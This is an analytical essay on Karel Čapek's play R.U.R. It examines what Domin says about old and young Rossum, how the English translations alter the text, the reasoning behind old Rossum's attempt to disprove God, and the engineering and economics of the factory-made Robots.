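# Old Rossum and Young Rossum in Karel Čapek's R.U.R.: Science and Industry

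## Who are the two Rossums, and how does the audience learn of them?

*R.U.R.* is a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek (1890–1938), published in Prague in November 1920. The title stands for Rossum's Universal Robots, the name of a company. An amateur company in Hradec Králové first performed the play on 2 January 1921. Literary Hub dates the National Theatre premiere in Prague to 25 January 1921 and the first performance in English, by the New York Theatre Guild, to 9 October 1922. The play introduced the word "robot", which Čapek's brother Josef suggested to him. Čapek's Robots are artificial workers made of a living tissue not found in nature, rather than metal machines, and a factory assembles them the way other factories assemble cars.

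That factory stands on an island and ships Robots all over the world. Helena Glory, a president's daughter, comes to argue for the Robots' rights and marries the director, Harry Domin. Ten years later Robots have replaced human labour, governments use them as soldiers, and people have stopped having children. At Helena's urging, Dr. Gall, one of the company's scientists, has secretly made a few hundred Robots more like human beings, and some of these lead a revolt. Helena burns the only written procedure for making Robots, hoping to end the trade. The Robots kill every human being except Alquist, the company's builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. The Robots cannot reproduce and will wear out in about twenty years, and Alquist cannot recover the procedure for them. In the last scene he finds two Robots, Primus and a second Helena, who love each other, and sends them out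 as a new Adam and Eve.

The company is named after two inventors, old Rossum, a physiologist, and young Rossum, an engineer, who never appear on stage. "Rossum" is the Czech word *rozum*, "reason", respelled to look like a foreign surname. Čapek told the London *Saturday Review* that the old inventor would be "Mr. Intellectual" in English, in remarks that appear in The MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*. Czech audiences can hear the pun whenever somebody names the firm, but it is lost in English except in the 1999 translation by Peter Majer and Cathy Porter, who call the old inventor Reason.

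Both men are dead when the play opens. The audience learns most of what it knows about them from Domin, who tells their story in the prologue to a visitor he has just met.

### Domin's story

In the Czech text of Čapek's *RUR*, old Rossum, a great physiologist "but then still a young scholar", goes to the island in 1920 to study sea animals. There he tries to imitate protoplasm, the older name for the living substance of cells, by chemical synthesis. In 1932 he finds a substance that behaves exactly like living matter although its chemical composition is different. He writes among his formulas that nature found only one way of organising living matter, and that he has found another that is simpler, quicker and easier to shape. Domin says that Rossum could have used it to make a jellyfish with the brain of Socrates or a worm fifty metres long, but that he had no sense of humour and settled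 on an ordinary vertebrate.

Old Rossum first tried to make an artificial dog. It took him "a number of years", and the result was something like a stunted calf that died within days. He then set out to make a man, copied down to the last gland, because, Domin says, he wanted to depose God by scientific means. After ten years of work he had made a man, who lived for three days.

Old Rossum's nephew, an engineer, calls it nonsense to spend ten years making a man, and says anyone who can't do it faster than nature should give up. He takes up anatomy himself. The two quarrel savagely, and the young man shuts his uncle up in a laboratory to potter with his "great miscarriages" while he starts manufacturing on his own. By Domin's account, Old Rossum literally curses him, then botches together two more monsters before somebody finds him dead in the laboratory. Young Rossum invents the Robot by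 reducing the human design to what work requires. He also tries to build giants four metres tall, but their legs snap.

Domin gives only two dates, 1920 and 1932. After 1932, Old Rossum spent "a number of years" on the dog and then ten on the man. If the dog took three or four years, the nephew is unlikely to have arrived before about 1945. Old Rossum may have been only about fifty-five by then, since he was a young scholar in 1920. If his last two monsters took him about as long as the dog and the man, he was still alive in his laboratory in the late 1950s.

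Domin gives no year for anything after 1932, so the date of the prologue is uncertain. A story summary in the 1923 acting edition places it "a few decades beyond the present day"; modern summaries tend to place it around the year 2000. The later date fits the details better, since by the time Helena arrives young Rossum has died too, the factory is making fifteen thousand Robots a day, and the history of the invention is in the schoolbooks. The start of the story was almost the present for its first audience, who heard in January 1921 that a young scientist had left for a distant island the year before.

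### How far to believe him

Čapek wrote the beginning of the speech almost without punctuation. Domin sits on his desk, gazes at Helena and recites it quickly, saying "full stop" aloud where one belongs and finishing with "uf", a gasp for breath. When Helena asks whether he knows it by heart, he says he does, and that physiology isn't his trade. A little later, after reaching catalysts, enzymes and hormones, he asks if she follows. She thinks she does, but only a little. "I don't, not at all," says Domin. He also admits to knowing no more about anatomy than she does. He is quite cheerful about his ignorance, but it leaves him in no position to judge the science when he calls old Rossum an "amazing lunatic".

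Domin is also giving a visitor the standard tour. He has told Helena that everyone who comes asks the same questions, and when he makes her promise to repeat nothing, she points out that the great secret is in all the schoolbooks. He then jumps down from the desk, sits beside her, and tells her something that isn't in the schoolbooks, that old Rossum was mad. This indiscretion seems to be part of a courtship, especially as Domin proposes marriage before the prologue ends.

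According to the schoolbooks, Old Rossum invented the Robots and the two great Rossums worked together. Domin calls this paid advertising and nonsense. He doesn't say who paid, but it was presumably the company he runs.

Domin, the firm's director, has some claim to be believed, because he tells a stranger that his own firm's publicity is false and volunteers that young Rossum, who founded the business, locked up his uncle. But the story he tells instead suits him at least as well as the publicity does. Posters for "the cheapest labour" hang on his office wall, and just before Helena comes in he is dictating the confirmation of an order for fifteen thousand Robots. Young Rossum invented the Robot and had the idea of making it cheap, so when Domin calls him a genius he is praising his own product. Domin's contempt for old Rossum reflects the same commercial interest, since spending ten years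 on one specimen is ridiculous only if you are counting units.

The facts Domin reports about old Rossum are more favorable than the adjectives he uses to describe him. He concedes that the man who lived three days had everything inside him that a man has, and that the work was astonishingly painstaking. He calls the discovery of the substance a tremendous moment. The schoolbooks are also less wrong than he suggests, because the two men did produce the Robot between them, even if they hated each other. Young Rossum could not have built Robots if his uncle had not first found the material, and decades later the factory still depends on old Rossum's manuscript, which is why Helena can stop production by burning it.

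Domin is the only source for the quarrels, the locked laboratory and the curse. Helena confirms that the schoolbooks tell the story differently, and Domin says that the dog and the man are in the company museum. He never claims, in telling the story, to have met either Rossum. In *Prove You're Not a Robot*, a review of a new translation, Bolton (2024) sees this as Čapek's method throughout. The characters all try to explain the world, and Čapek gives none of them a privileged position. This fits Domin well, except that nobody who knew the Rossums offers a rival version. It is probably sensible to accept the events provisionally and discount both Domin's compliments and his insults.

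Čapek called the prologue an introductory comedy, and much of its humor comes from Domin.

### What the translations change

Readers in English often meet a somewhat different Domin. Čejková (2023), in *The upcoming book "R.U.R. and the Vision of Artificial Life"*, thinks the most used English text is probably still the first, from 1923, the adaptation by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair that the Theatre Guild used for the American premiere. In this version, the introductory comedy becomes Act One of "a fantastic melodrama".

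In the Czech text, Domin introduces young Rossum as *synovec starého*, "the old man's nephew". In the 1923 English version, Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, he says only, "Then up came young Rossum, an engineer." Without further information, most people will assume that the two Rossums are father and son, and Jerz's study guide *RUR* (1999) mistakenly refers to the company's "father-and-son founders". David Wyllie's later translation, Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1921), has "Rossum's nephew", as does Bolton's review of Štěpán Šimek's translation of the 1920 first edition. The relationship makes a small difference to the story, because a son might have grown up with the old man's project, whereas the nephew comes to it from outside, already an engineer, and immediately condemns it.

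A bigger loss comes when Helena asks about the young man. In the Czech, Domin answers that young Rossum was a new age, "the age of production after the age of knowledge". This is the only point in his account where he treats the family quarrel as history, with each man standing for an era. The 1923 version omits the line and goes straight on to anatomy, where young Rossum also loses some credit. In the Czech he sees at once that the human body is too complicated, but in the English "anyone who has looked into human anatomy" would have seen it. Wyllie keeps the line about the two ages but translates *poznání* as "research", although the Czech word is broader and closer to "knowledge" or "understanding".

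The evidence doesn't quite show that Selver and Playfair cut the line. Čapek revised the play early on; Krausová (2016), in *Vizuální interpretace díla Karla Čapka R.U.R.*, a thesis on the book's covers and illustrations, lists editions from 1920, spring and autumn 1921, and 1922. Selver seems to have worked from the 1920 text or something near it. His 1923 English version includes a sentence to the effect that a working machine must not play the piano. The later Czech has no such sentence, but Bolton quotes a matching one, with a violin instead of a piano, from Šimek's translation of the 1920 edition. So Čapek wrote the sentence and later cut it. He may likewise have added the "age of production" in revision, in which case Selver never saw it.

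There is also no single 1923 text to blame. Blackbird's *Variant Editions of R.U.R. in Translation* (2022) describes three different English versions with a 1923 copyright, from Doubleday, Samuel French and Oxford University Press. The readings given here come from Project Gutenberg's English text, which is the Samuel French version. A class blog, *RUR* (2013), quotes the scholar Robert Philmus, who called the result "translation by committee" and argued that neither of the two editions he knew was Selver's original work.

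The committee, whoever they were, made Domin more charming and a little less ignorant. In the Czech, he confesses that he understands nothing, but at that point in Čapek's 1923 English version he says "Never mind" and arranges a cushion behind Helena's back. He also brings her flowers, offers cigarettes and sweets, and kisses her hand. By the time he explains that making artificial workers is like making gasoline motors, she is not interested, according to a stage direction. Critics of this version usually object to more serious changes. Bolton calls its changes "drastic and unacceptable", and Kinyon (1999), in *The Phenomenology of Robots*, most regrets the loss of Damon, a Robot leader she considers central to the play's philosophy. Damon has little to do with the Rossums, though, and their portrayal suffers mostly from the changes to the lines discussed above.

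Wyllie is closer to the Czech but has slips of his own, and two of them matter here. He turns the schoolbooks into "papers". Puffery in a newspaper is ordinary business; a company that has bought its way into children's reading books has bought the official history. And where the Czech nephew starts manufacturing *po inženýrsku*, "engineer-fashion", Wyllie's Čapek has him proceed "in a proper scientific way", which hands the engineer the very title that belongs to his uncle. (Both English versions also give old Rossum the option of "a Medusa with the brain of Socrates". The Czech *medúza* is a jellyfish, a likelier thought for a man studying sea animals.)

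The free Czech text at Project Gutenberg, Čapek's *R.U.R.* (2004), matches the 1994 Prague edition on the nephew and the two ages. The two texts differ elsewhere in Domin's story, apparently through careless typing. In the Gutenberg text, Old Rossum is a great *filozof* (philosopher) instead of a *fyziolog* (physiologist), and his nephew sets out to *vyprávět* (narrate) the product instead of *vyrábět* (manufacture) it. Domin's next remark, that physiology isn't his trade, confirms that Old Rossum was a physiologist.

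## What did old Rossum want to prove, and could his experiment prove it?

In the Czech *RUR*, Domin describes old Rossum's discovery of 1932 as a gob of some colloidal jelly that a dog wouldn't eat. (A colloid is a mixture in which very fine particles of one substance stay suspended in another, as in glue.) If old Rossum was right that the jelly offered a second way of organising living matter, then living things have their present chemistry by accident. Domin imagines him over the test tube, picturing a new tree of life that begins with a rotifer, a microscopic water animal, and ends with a man made of different stuff from us. The rotifer is poorly translated in English, as "some sort of a beetle" in Čapek's 1923 version and "a tiny coil of life" in Wyllie's.

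In the 1923 text, Domin also says that the artificial matter had "a raging thirst for life" and that Rossum could sow it or mix it together, which didn't work with natural albumen. The later Czech text has no such lines.

Čapek had little sympathy with what old Rossum wanted to prove, but he found old Rossum's chemistry believable, at least by 1935. In a newspaper column that year, he grumbled that the modern world had replaced his "scientific robots" with technological ones (Čapek, 1935). Bolton quotes another part of the column, where Čapek recalls thinking of modern chemistry, which had found substances in "various emulsions (or whatever they are called)" that behave in some ways like living matter.

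### Why the copy has a navel

With a substance like that, Rossum could have stopped at the rotifer, because making any living thing from lifeless chemicals would have gone a long way towards showing that life needs no special ingredient. But his quarrel was with the God who made man, so he went on to man, and he insisted on including the appendix, the tonsils, the navel and even the sex glands. Domin calls all this useless, then admits with some embarrassment that sex glands do have a use, though not in people made in a factory.

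Copying a man down to the appendix is absurd as engineering, but it makes sense as a proof. Froese, in *What is 'the Secret of Life'?*, calls old Rossum's materialism an ideological commitment and his nephew's only a convenience. That commitment requires a whole man. If Rossum had left out the appendix, anyone unwilling to give up God could have replied that this was a clever animal in the shape of a man, and that God was responsible for whatever was missing. Rossum couldn't know in advance which part his opponents would pick, and he may not have known which parts mattered, so the safest course was to copy everything. Biologists still have trouble knowing which parts matter, and why, in far simpler creatures. Porcar and Peretó (2018), in *Creating life and the media*, mention a bacterium with a deliberately minimal genome in which almost a third of the essential genes have no known function.

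The navel is the oddest item on the list of organs. It is the scar of an umbilical cord, which Rossum's man never had, so Rossum can only have included it for the sake of exactness. The 1923 version drops the list, and with it the best evidence that Rossum wanted a proof and had no interest in making a worker.

Old Rossum could copy a man's organs but not the material they are made of. An opponent could therefore say that his artificial man wasn't human. Rossum would have to answer that a body's organisation makes it human and its chemistry doesn't matter. A materialist can reasonably hold that view, but Rossum has to assume it before his experiment counts as evidence about real people.

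### The proof

Domin puts the aim in one sentence. Rossum wanted to supply proof *že nebylo žádného pánaboha zapotřebí*, "that there had been no need of any Lord God". The verb is in the past tense, so this is a claim about how man came to exist. Spelled out, the argument seems to be:

1. It is possible to make a real man from lifeless matter by chemical and physical means alone.
2. If it is possible to make a man that way, then men could have come into existence that way in the first place.
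3. So there was never any need of a God to account for man.

The experiment bears only on the first premise. A living copy would have been strong evidence for it, and would have finished off the stronger forms of vitalism, the view that living things contain some force or principle that chemistry can't supply. The trouble is the word "real". Many believers hold that a man has a soul as well as a body, and Domin vouches only for the copy's organs. He doesn't say whether it ever opened its eyes. Froese points out that dissecting a living being turns up only "messy biochemistry", never the experience that goes with it, so a perfect set of organs leaves the question open. (The same is true of everyone else one meets. If the copy had lived for years, and talked and complained like other people, denying him a soul would have looked like special pleading.)

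A medieval theologian could have accepted that Rossum had made a living man and still believed in God. Theologians had considered a similar case long before Rossum, when alchemists claimed to have made a homunculus, a little artificial man. *Man Made* (Ball, 2016), a history of synthetic life, describes their response. They feared that an alchemist who animated matter would force God to give it a soul, since only God could. They didn't fear that this would make God unnecessary. They also wondered whether a creature not descended from Adam would have original sin. *Historical paradigm shifts in defining life* (Budisa and Levin, 2025) recounts how Christian scholasticism adopted Aristotle's doctrine that living things could arise from nonliving matter.

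The second premise is weaker. Rossum was himself a designer, copying the human body. If he had succeeded, he would have shown that a designer can make a man from chemicals, which people who believe that God designed man already think. *On the Origin of Samples* (2016), a paper on how to tell engineered organisms from evolved ones, similarly says that finding synthetic life in the wild would prove nothing about gods, "only that engineering took place". Even the useless organs weaken Rossum's case. The appendix is normally a problem for anyone who thinks that somebody designed the human body, since it is hard to see why a designer would include it, but Rossum's man would have had one because his maker put it in on purpose.

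The second premise may still be true. The theory of evolution gives good reasons to think that humans came about without a designer, but those reasons don't depend on Rossum's experiment. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane treated how to make an organism and how life began as separate questions at a 1963 conference on the origin of life. Porcar and Peretó report that he was more interested in the specifications for a synthetic organism than in working out what the first organism had been.

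Rossum could have tested his historical claim better by leaving the jelly alone in a tank. If something like a rotifer had eventually appeared, he would have had evidence that life can develop without anyone's help. This would probably have taken more time than he had, and Domin says the next task was to get life out of the test tube and speed up its development. But every time Rossum intervened, he made the result less relevant to what he wanted to prove.

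Even if both premises are true, they show only that there was no need of God. He could still exist, and could even have made man, just as lighting a fire with a match doesn't show that lightning didn't start the last one. Domin calls Rossum an old atheist, and no doubt he was, but to get from this conclusion to atheism Rossum needs a further principle, perhaps that nobody should believe in a thing that explains nothing. Many believers would reply that they never believed in God as an explanation. Čapek told an English paper that the old man wished to prove God "unnecessary and absurd", but no experiment in physiology could show that God is absurd.

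In the 1923 version Rossum wants to prove "that God was no longer necessary", which is a different claim. It allows that God may have been necessary once and holds that science has now taken over the work. This is much easier to prove. A living artificial man would do it, and it no longer matters that he had a designer, because the designer is the replacement. The same version has Rossum wanting to become "a sort of scientific substitute for God", where the Czech has him wanting to depose God. English audiences therefore met a man who was after God's job, while the Czech Rossum wants to show that the post never needed filling. (Domin's "depose" does muddle this, since nobody can depose a king who never reigned. He is no more careful with theology than with physiology.)

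Old Rossum's failures don't show that God was needed, because a botched synthesis mostly reflects the chemist's skill. They might even count as a partial success. His artificial man lived for three days, and if all its life came from a test tube, Rossum had shown that life could be made without God, though not that a real man could. The Robots later confirm that the substance works, but his nephew left too much out of them for them to count as the real man that the first premise requires.

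### Slime, salts and sea urchins

Čapek thought of old Rossum as a nineteenth-century type, and Rossum's starting point does date from that century. Ball traces it to 1835, when the French anatomist Félix Dujardin crushed microscopic animals to a pulp and claimed to have found the primordial living substance. The Czech physiologist Jan Purkinje named it protoplasm four years later. In the 1860s Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's champion, believed he had found this "physical basis of life" in slime from the sea floor. The slime turned out to be a product of seawater reacting with the alcohol that preserved his specimens. Ernst Haeckel, the leading German Darwinist, attributed a kind of vital force to all matter, down to the atoms. On that view there is no gap between dead and living matter for God to bridge, so Rossum's experiment would be unnecessary.

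By 1920 the idea of one universal living jelly was out of date. Ball says it became untenable early in the twentieth century, once chemists saw how many different enzymes living things contain. But a few scientists had meanwhile moved from looking for the living substance to trying to imitate it, or to start life by chemical means.

In France, Stéphane Leduc grew mineral shapes in salt solutions. According to *Biomimetic Chemistry and Synthetic Biology*, he hoped to reproduce the forms, colours, textures and movements of living things, and he called this programme "synthetic biology". In 1899 Jacques Loeb, a German physiologist working at the marine laboratory in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, got unfertilised sea-urchin eggs to develop by treating them with salts. As Elliott explains in *Jacques Loeb (1859-1924)*, this refuted the idea that an egg can't develop without sperm. Newspapers reported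 that Loeb had created life, although he had started with an egg, and *Scientific American* called him "the Scientific Frankenstein". Loeb did consider making life from inanimate matter the goal of biology, and in a 1902 interview he said he wanted to take life in his hands and play with it.

Loeb was also one of Leduc's sharpest critics. Porcar and Peretó quote his objection that such imitations could not build an organism's complex compounds from simple ones. They looked alive but had no metabolism. Rossum's jelly presumably passes this test, given what grows out of it. But Domin's phrase "behaved exactly like living matter" is also something an admirer of Leduc might have said from looking at his imitations.

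Čapek did not entirely invent old Rossum's motive. Porcar and Peretó find hostility to vitalism throughout these early attempts, and say that Catholic priests who did science fully understood what was at stake. Even the idea of making a human being had appeared in newspapers. In October 1910 *The New York Times* falsely reported that a Mexican scientist, Alfonso Herrera, had formed a human embryo by chemical combination.

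The likeness between Rossum's trip to study sea animals and Huxley's slime or Loeb's urchins isn't evidence that Čapek had either man in mind. The chemistry Čapek recalled in 1935 was about emulsions, and he named no chemist. Bolton assumes that Čapek knew nothing of chemical gardens, which are growths like Leduc's.

### Blasphemy

Helena's old nurse, Nána, objects to the experiment on religious grounds, whether or not it works. In Act One of *RUR* she says that making robots, which she calls scarecrows, by machine is the Devil's prompting, a blasphemy and an insult to the Lord who created us in his image. Later, when Helena reads out that a week has passed without a single birth, Nána announces the end of the world. She says that people dared in their devilish pride to create as God does, and that God, who once drove man out of paradise, will now drive him out of the whole world.

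Nána is talking about the Robots and never mentions old Rossum, though her charge of pride fits him better than it fits the people at the factory, who mostly want to sell things. The charge isn't an objection to his proof. If he is right that God was never needed, Nána may still be right that it was insolent to try to prove it, though if there is no God, he has insulted nobody. Her prophecy comes true, but the play offers other reasons for that.

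John Jordan makes a secular version of her complaint in The MIT Press Reader. He finds that *R.U.R.* owes a substantial debt to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, published about a century earlier. In both works, he argues, human beings show hubris by trying to create artificial life and are punished with bloodshed. This is true of *R.U.R.* as a whole, but less true of old Rossum. His artificial man hurt no one, and his nephew designed the Robots that do the killing. Jordan also shows only that the two works are alike, not that Čapek borrowed from Shelley. Čapek seems to have considered the risk of hubris, at least in his own case. Eric Trump's review *Go to Hell, Robots!* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024) quotes him as claiming to have imagined his Robots with "the metaphysical humility of a spiritualist".

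A better complaint against old Rossum is that he was cruel. *Origin of life from a maker's perspective* (2022), a paper on building cells from nonliving parts, defends Frankenstein's creature as a human being who is capable of emotions and whom people reject because he is unfamiliar. If old Rossum succeeded even partly, the same might be true of the man he made, who is now in the company museum. Domin remarks only on how horrible the man looked, and Helena, who has come to the island to defend the Robots, doesn't ask what his three days of life were like.

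### The chemists who like him

Old Rossum's most sympathetic readers have been scientists. *R.U.R. and the Vision of Artificial Life* (2024), which Jitka Čejková edited for MIT Press, combines Šimek's translation with twenty essays, mostly by researchers who try to build or simulate living systems. Čejková, a chemical engineer, opens her introduction (reprinted on Literary Hub) with Rossum's note about the second way of organising living matter. She says any scientist in her field would love to make such a discovery, but nobody has so far.

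Čejková works with something similar to old Rossum's jelly. Her droplets of decanol, an oily alcohol, move towards some chemicals, put out tentacles and can find their way out of a maze. She calls them "liquid robots". Loeb's objection to Leduc would probably also apply to them, but she claims only that they partly imitate living cells. In another essay, which Issues in Science and Technology describes, Nathaniel Virgo wonders whether the right chemicals in the right conditions might yield new forms of life, useful for finding drugs or disposing of waste. Some roboticists are also turning to chemistry. *Receptogenesis in a Vascularized Robotic Embodiment* (2026) calls it "an undertapped toolkit in robotics" and describes a robot that pipes ingredients through its body and makes a new part where a stimulus sets off the reaction.

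Bolton thinks the strangest thing about the essays is that they hardly discuss the hubris of creating life in a laboratory. He has a point, given how much of the play is about it. But it is hard to see hubris towards God in an experiment with a droplet of decanol, and most of these researchers have taken up only the first half of old Rossum's project. They want to know whether living matter can be organised in another way, and they aren't making a man or trying to settle anything about God.

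Froese takes up the other half and disagrees with old Rossum, concluding that in practice life can only come from life. Taken strictly, this can't be right, because the first living thing must have come from something that wasn't alive. But Froese is mainly thinking of consciousness, and there his case is better. Old Rossum's man had only three days in a laboratory, and Froese argues that a human body becomes a person only over time, by growing up among other people.

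## What did young Rossum leave out of the human being, and what did it cost?

Young Rossum first did away with growing up. His rule was that anyone who couldn't make a man faster than nature should give up. Nature takes nine months to produce a baby but nearly twenty years to produce a worker, so on a strict reading his uncle, who took ten years to make a man, had already met this test. Young Rossum's Robots come out of the factory full-grown. Fabry, the company's technical director, has since turned this into a principle, and in the Czech *RUR* he tells Helena that every speeding-up is progress and that the whole of childhood is, technically speaking, sheer nonsense, "simply lost time".

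### The violin and the engine

Young Rossum then looked over human anatomy, decided that a good engineer would have made it simpler, and began testing what he could leave out. Domin, who sells the resulting robots, enthusiastically reports his reasoning that man feels joy, plays the violin, wants to go for a walk, and needs to do many other things that are really unnecessary.

Domin tells Helena that the things young Rossum left out are unnecessary when a man has to weave, say, or add up figures. He says making artificial workers is the same as making oil engines, and an oil engine shouldn't have tassels and ornaments.

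Domin supplies the condition only after Helena objects, and he soon drops it. With the condition, his claim is true but not very interesting, since joy doesn't help anyone add. But a few lines later he says that young Rossum threw out everything that doesn't directly serve work of any kind, and so threw out the human being and made the Robot. That doesn't follow, because an ability that is useless for one job may be needed for another. Nobody needs a sense of taste to weave, but the Robots also cook for the directors, and they cook badly because they can't taste anything. When Helena stays for a meal, the directors have to put on aprons and make it themselves. Looms already existed for weaving alone. Young Rossum's company sells *universal* Robots, and the more kinds of work a customer might give them, the harder it is to know in advance which abilities they can do without.

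The engine is also a poor comparison. An engine gains nothing from tassels, but a worker benefits a good deal from joy, which is unnecessary only to the person who wants the cloth the worker makes.

Domin then asks Helena which worker is best from a practical point of view. She suggests an honest and devoted one. He disagrees and says the best worker is the cheapest, the one with the fewest needs. Her answer is reasonable, and an ordinary Robot would probably satisfy it too, since it has no desires that would lead it to steal or leave.

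The translations obscure some of this. In the Czech, Helena protests, but in Wyllie's translation she says "Oh, I see!" and accepts the step she ought to question. The Czech Domin wants both the simplest possible production and the best possible product. Wyllie merges these requirements, so that simpler production makes a better product, a claim the factory's later troubles put in doubt. In Čapek's 1923 English version, Domin adds that young Rossum rejected "everything that makes man more expensive". The later Czech doesn't include this, but the line is a fair summary of young Rossum's test.

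Some unnecessary human features came back anyway. Sulla, Domin's Robot typist, has fine down on her cheeks, which he considers typical of blondes. The factory makes female Robots, although sex means nothing to them, because customers are used to female servants, shop assistants and typists.

### Fifteen thousand a day

Domin describes the factory to Helena before the tour he has promised her. Troughs like those for bread dough each mix the material for a thousand Robots. There are vats for livers and brains, a bone factory, and a spinning mill for nerves, veins and kilometres of digestive tube. In the assembly shop, workers put the parts together "like automobiles". Each worker adds one part, and the body moves automatically to the next worker.

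The new Robots then go to a drying room and a warehouse, where, Domin says, they "work". Helena is horrified that they have to start so soon, but he means that they work as new furniture does while the wood is settling. Their insides are knitting together, and much in them is still growing. "We have to leave a little room for natural development," he explains, although the factory's founder set out to beat nature. Meanwhile the Robots learn to speak, write and count. Domin's word for this schooling, *apretovat*, is a textile term for putting the finish on cloth.

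The factory turns out 15,000 Robots a day this way, not counting a steady percentage of rejects, which go to the stamping mill. The Hamburg order that Domin is dictating when Helena arrives equals one day's output.

Readers of the 1923 version miss the end of this description, because Helena changes the subject after the digestive tubes. The other figures differ in smaller ways:

| | Czech text | 1923 version | Wyllie |
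|---|---|---|---|
| Robots made per day | 15,000 | not given | 15,000 |
| Price of a Robot, with clothes | $120 | $150 | $120 |
| Price fifteen years earlier | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost per hour, with food | ¾ cent | ¾ cent | ¾ cent |
| Price of bread | 2 cents a pound | 2 cents a pound | 2 cents a loaf |
| Forecast for five years' time | all prices at a tenth | all prices at a tenth | bread at a tenth of a cent |
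| Height of the giant Robots | 4 metres | 12 feet | 4 metres |

Wyllie's forecast is a slip, since a tenth of two cents is a fifth of a cent. The $150 may come from an earlier Czech edition. In the later Czech text, 150 is the price of a tropical Robot on one of Domin's posters.

A fall from $10,000 to $120 in fifteen years is a drop of about a quarter every year. In *R.U.R. and the Test of Time*, the computer scientist Susan Stepney (2020) compares the 1923 version's price of $150 with that of the Ford Model T, which sold for $260 in 1925. At the Czech price, a customer could have bought two Robots for the price of one car. Stepney reads the play as literal science fiction and tries to work out how its world fits together. She finds the Robots much like the androids of modern fiction, except that a later writer would probably have grown them quickly in a vat instead of assembling them.

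Young Rossum's concern with needs also makes financial sense. The better Robots last perhaps twenty years, so at ten hours a day the $120 price comes to about a sixth of a cent an hour. Busman, the commercial director, puts the hourly cost of a Robot at three quarters of a cent with food. Most of the expense is therefore upkeep, which would rise if Robots needed more. Fabry reckons that one Robot replaces two and a half workers. Over twenty years it would do fifty years of human labour, about one long career, without a childhood or old age.

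### Giants

Young Rossum's one recorded attempt to add to the human design was a line of four-metre giants, the Super-Robots, whose legs kept cracking. Domin calls this playing at God and supposes our planet is a little small for giants.

He has this backwards, because a smaller planet of the same density would have weaker gravity and would suit giants better. Giants struggle because weight increases faster than strength as height increases. If you double a man's height and keep his proportions, he weighs eight times as much, but his bones have only four times the cross-section to carry it. At four metres, each square centimetre of bone bears more than twice the normal load. Galileo explained this in 1638, so an engineer should have known it.

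The company went back to making Robots of natural size. It ended up copying God's choice of human height, although Domin has just told Helena that God had no idea of modern technology.

### Pain and other omissions

Dr. Gall, the head of research, is trying to correct a more serious mistake when Helena arrives. The Robots feel almost no bodily pain because young Rossum simplified the nervous system too much. A Robot will put its hand into a machine, break off a finger or smash its head without minding. Gall is therefore making pain nerves. When Helena asks why he would give the Robots pain if he won't give them a soul, he answers, "For industrial reasons." She asks if they will be happier, and he says they will be less happy but technically more perfect.

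Young Rossum left out pain because it doesn't directly serve work, and on most days a weaver is better off without it. But pain protects the body, which has to last if the worker is to keep working. People born unable to feel pain, like the Robots, often injure themselves badly. Gall's plan to give the Robots pain is sensible engineering, but nobody at the factory asks what it will be like for them. Fabry is happy to join Helena's League of Humanity because he dislikes damaged goods and thinks machines should be treated well.

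Anna Parker, in Engelsberg Ideas' *Karel Čapek's robots took on a life of their own*, thinks this new capacity to suffer leads the Robots to recognise their exploitation and revolt. A Robot does say in Act Three that horror and pain turned them from machines into souls. But Gall traces the revolt to a separate change, which he began about seven years after the conversation about pain nerves. Parker also credits the whole design to a single "Dr. Rossum", so readers can't see that Gall is repairing the nephew's work rather than the uncle's.

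The Robots also have seizures. Sometimes a Robot throws down whatever it is holding, stands still and grinds its teeth, and then it has to go to the stamping mill. Hallemeier, who is in charge of Robot psychology, compares this "Robot cramp" to epilepsy. Domin calls it a production fault. "No, no, that's a soul!" says Helena, and Fabry asks whether she thinks a soul begins with grinding teeth.

Domin and Helena could both be right, because a production fault is anything in the product that the maker didn't intend, and young Rossum certainly didn't intend a soul. His uncle had played safe by copying every gland. Young Rossum removed parts as if he knew which ones mattered, but if he didn't know what a soul depends on, he couldn't be sure he had left it out. Still, Helena has little evidence at this stage. When the Robot Radius runs wild ten years later, Gall examines him and says that this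 was *not* Robot cramp but defiance, rage or revolt, so he evidently thinks the ordinary seizures are something else. The 1923 version offers more support for Helena's view, since she already suggests in the prologue that the cramp is "a sort of revolt". Parker wonders whether Čapek's own spinal disease inspired the cramp. It may have, though the Robots drop their tools and gnash their teeth, which are not obvious symptoms of spinal disease.

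Domin doesn't regard the Robots' lack of originality as a fault. He says they could recite a twenty-volume encyclopaedia in order but never think of anything new, and that they would do quite well as university teachers. This does no harm as long as there are people to do the inventing. In Act Three the only person left is Alquist, an elderly builder. The Robots have increased their output until they have nowhere left to put it, but their machines for making Robots produce only bloody lumps of flesh, and they have to beg him to do their research.

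By then the Robots badly need replacements, because they wear out and can't have children. Domin's point that factory-made people don't need sex glands holds only while the factory can keep making them. Leaving the glands out also benefits the seller, although Domin doesn't mention it, because a customer whose Robots could breed might never place a second order.

In the prologue, Fabry calls it great progress "to give birth by machine". The Robot leader Damon uses the same phrase in Act Three, when he promises to build a thousand "steam mothers" and pour out a river of life. Wyllie's translation loses the echo, because Fabry talks of giving birth *to* a machine and the mothers become "steam machines". When Alquist tells the Robots to breed like animals if they want to live, one replies that people did not let them. Wyllie translates this as people "did not make us able to breed", which sounds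 like a design defect, while the Czech sounds more like a grievance.

### Taylor and Ford

Young Rossum's method resembles one that engineers were applying to real workers. The American Frederick Taylor, the pioneer of scientific management, broke jobs down into small tasks, timed them, and cut out any movement that didn't contribute to the result. Parker cites Taylor's view, from 1911, that an efficient shop floor needed only "hands". Young Rossum simplified the worker instead of the job. Taylor offered his men higher pay to follow his instructions, so he still depended on their wanting something. Hallemeier finds the idea of paying Robots comical, since nothing pleases them and they would have nothing to buy. They also work without encouragement, and the factory has to sound a whistle at noon because they don't know when to stop.

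The debt to Henry Ford is easier to see. Ford introduced his moving assembly line for cars in 1913, seven years before Čapek published the play, and Domin himself makes the comparison with cars, though nobody in the play mentions Ford or Taylor by name. So many of Ford's workers quit because they disliked the line that in 1914 he roughly doubled their pay to keep them. Robots would have spared him that expense, but Ford's workers could spend their wages, including on cars, while a worker designed to have as few needs as possible would buy very little.

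Parker also mentions a section on keeping workers healthy, titled "Repairing Men Like Boilers", in a book by Ford. It dates from 1929, too late to have influenced Čapek, but it suggests that Domin's comparison of workers to engines was hardly a satirical exaggeration.

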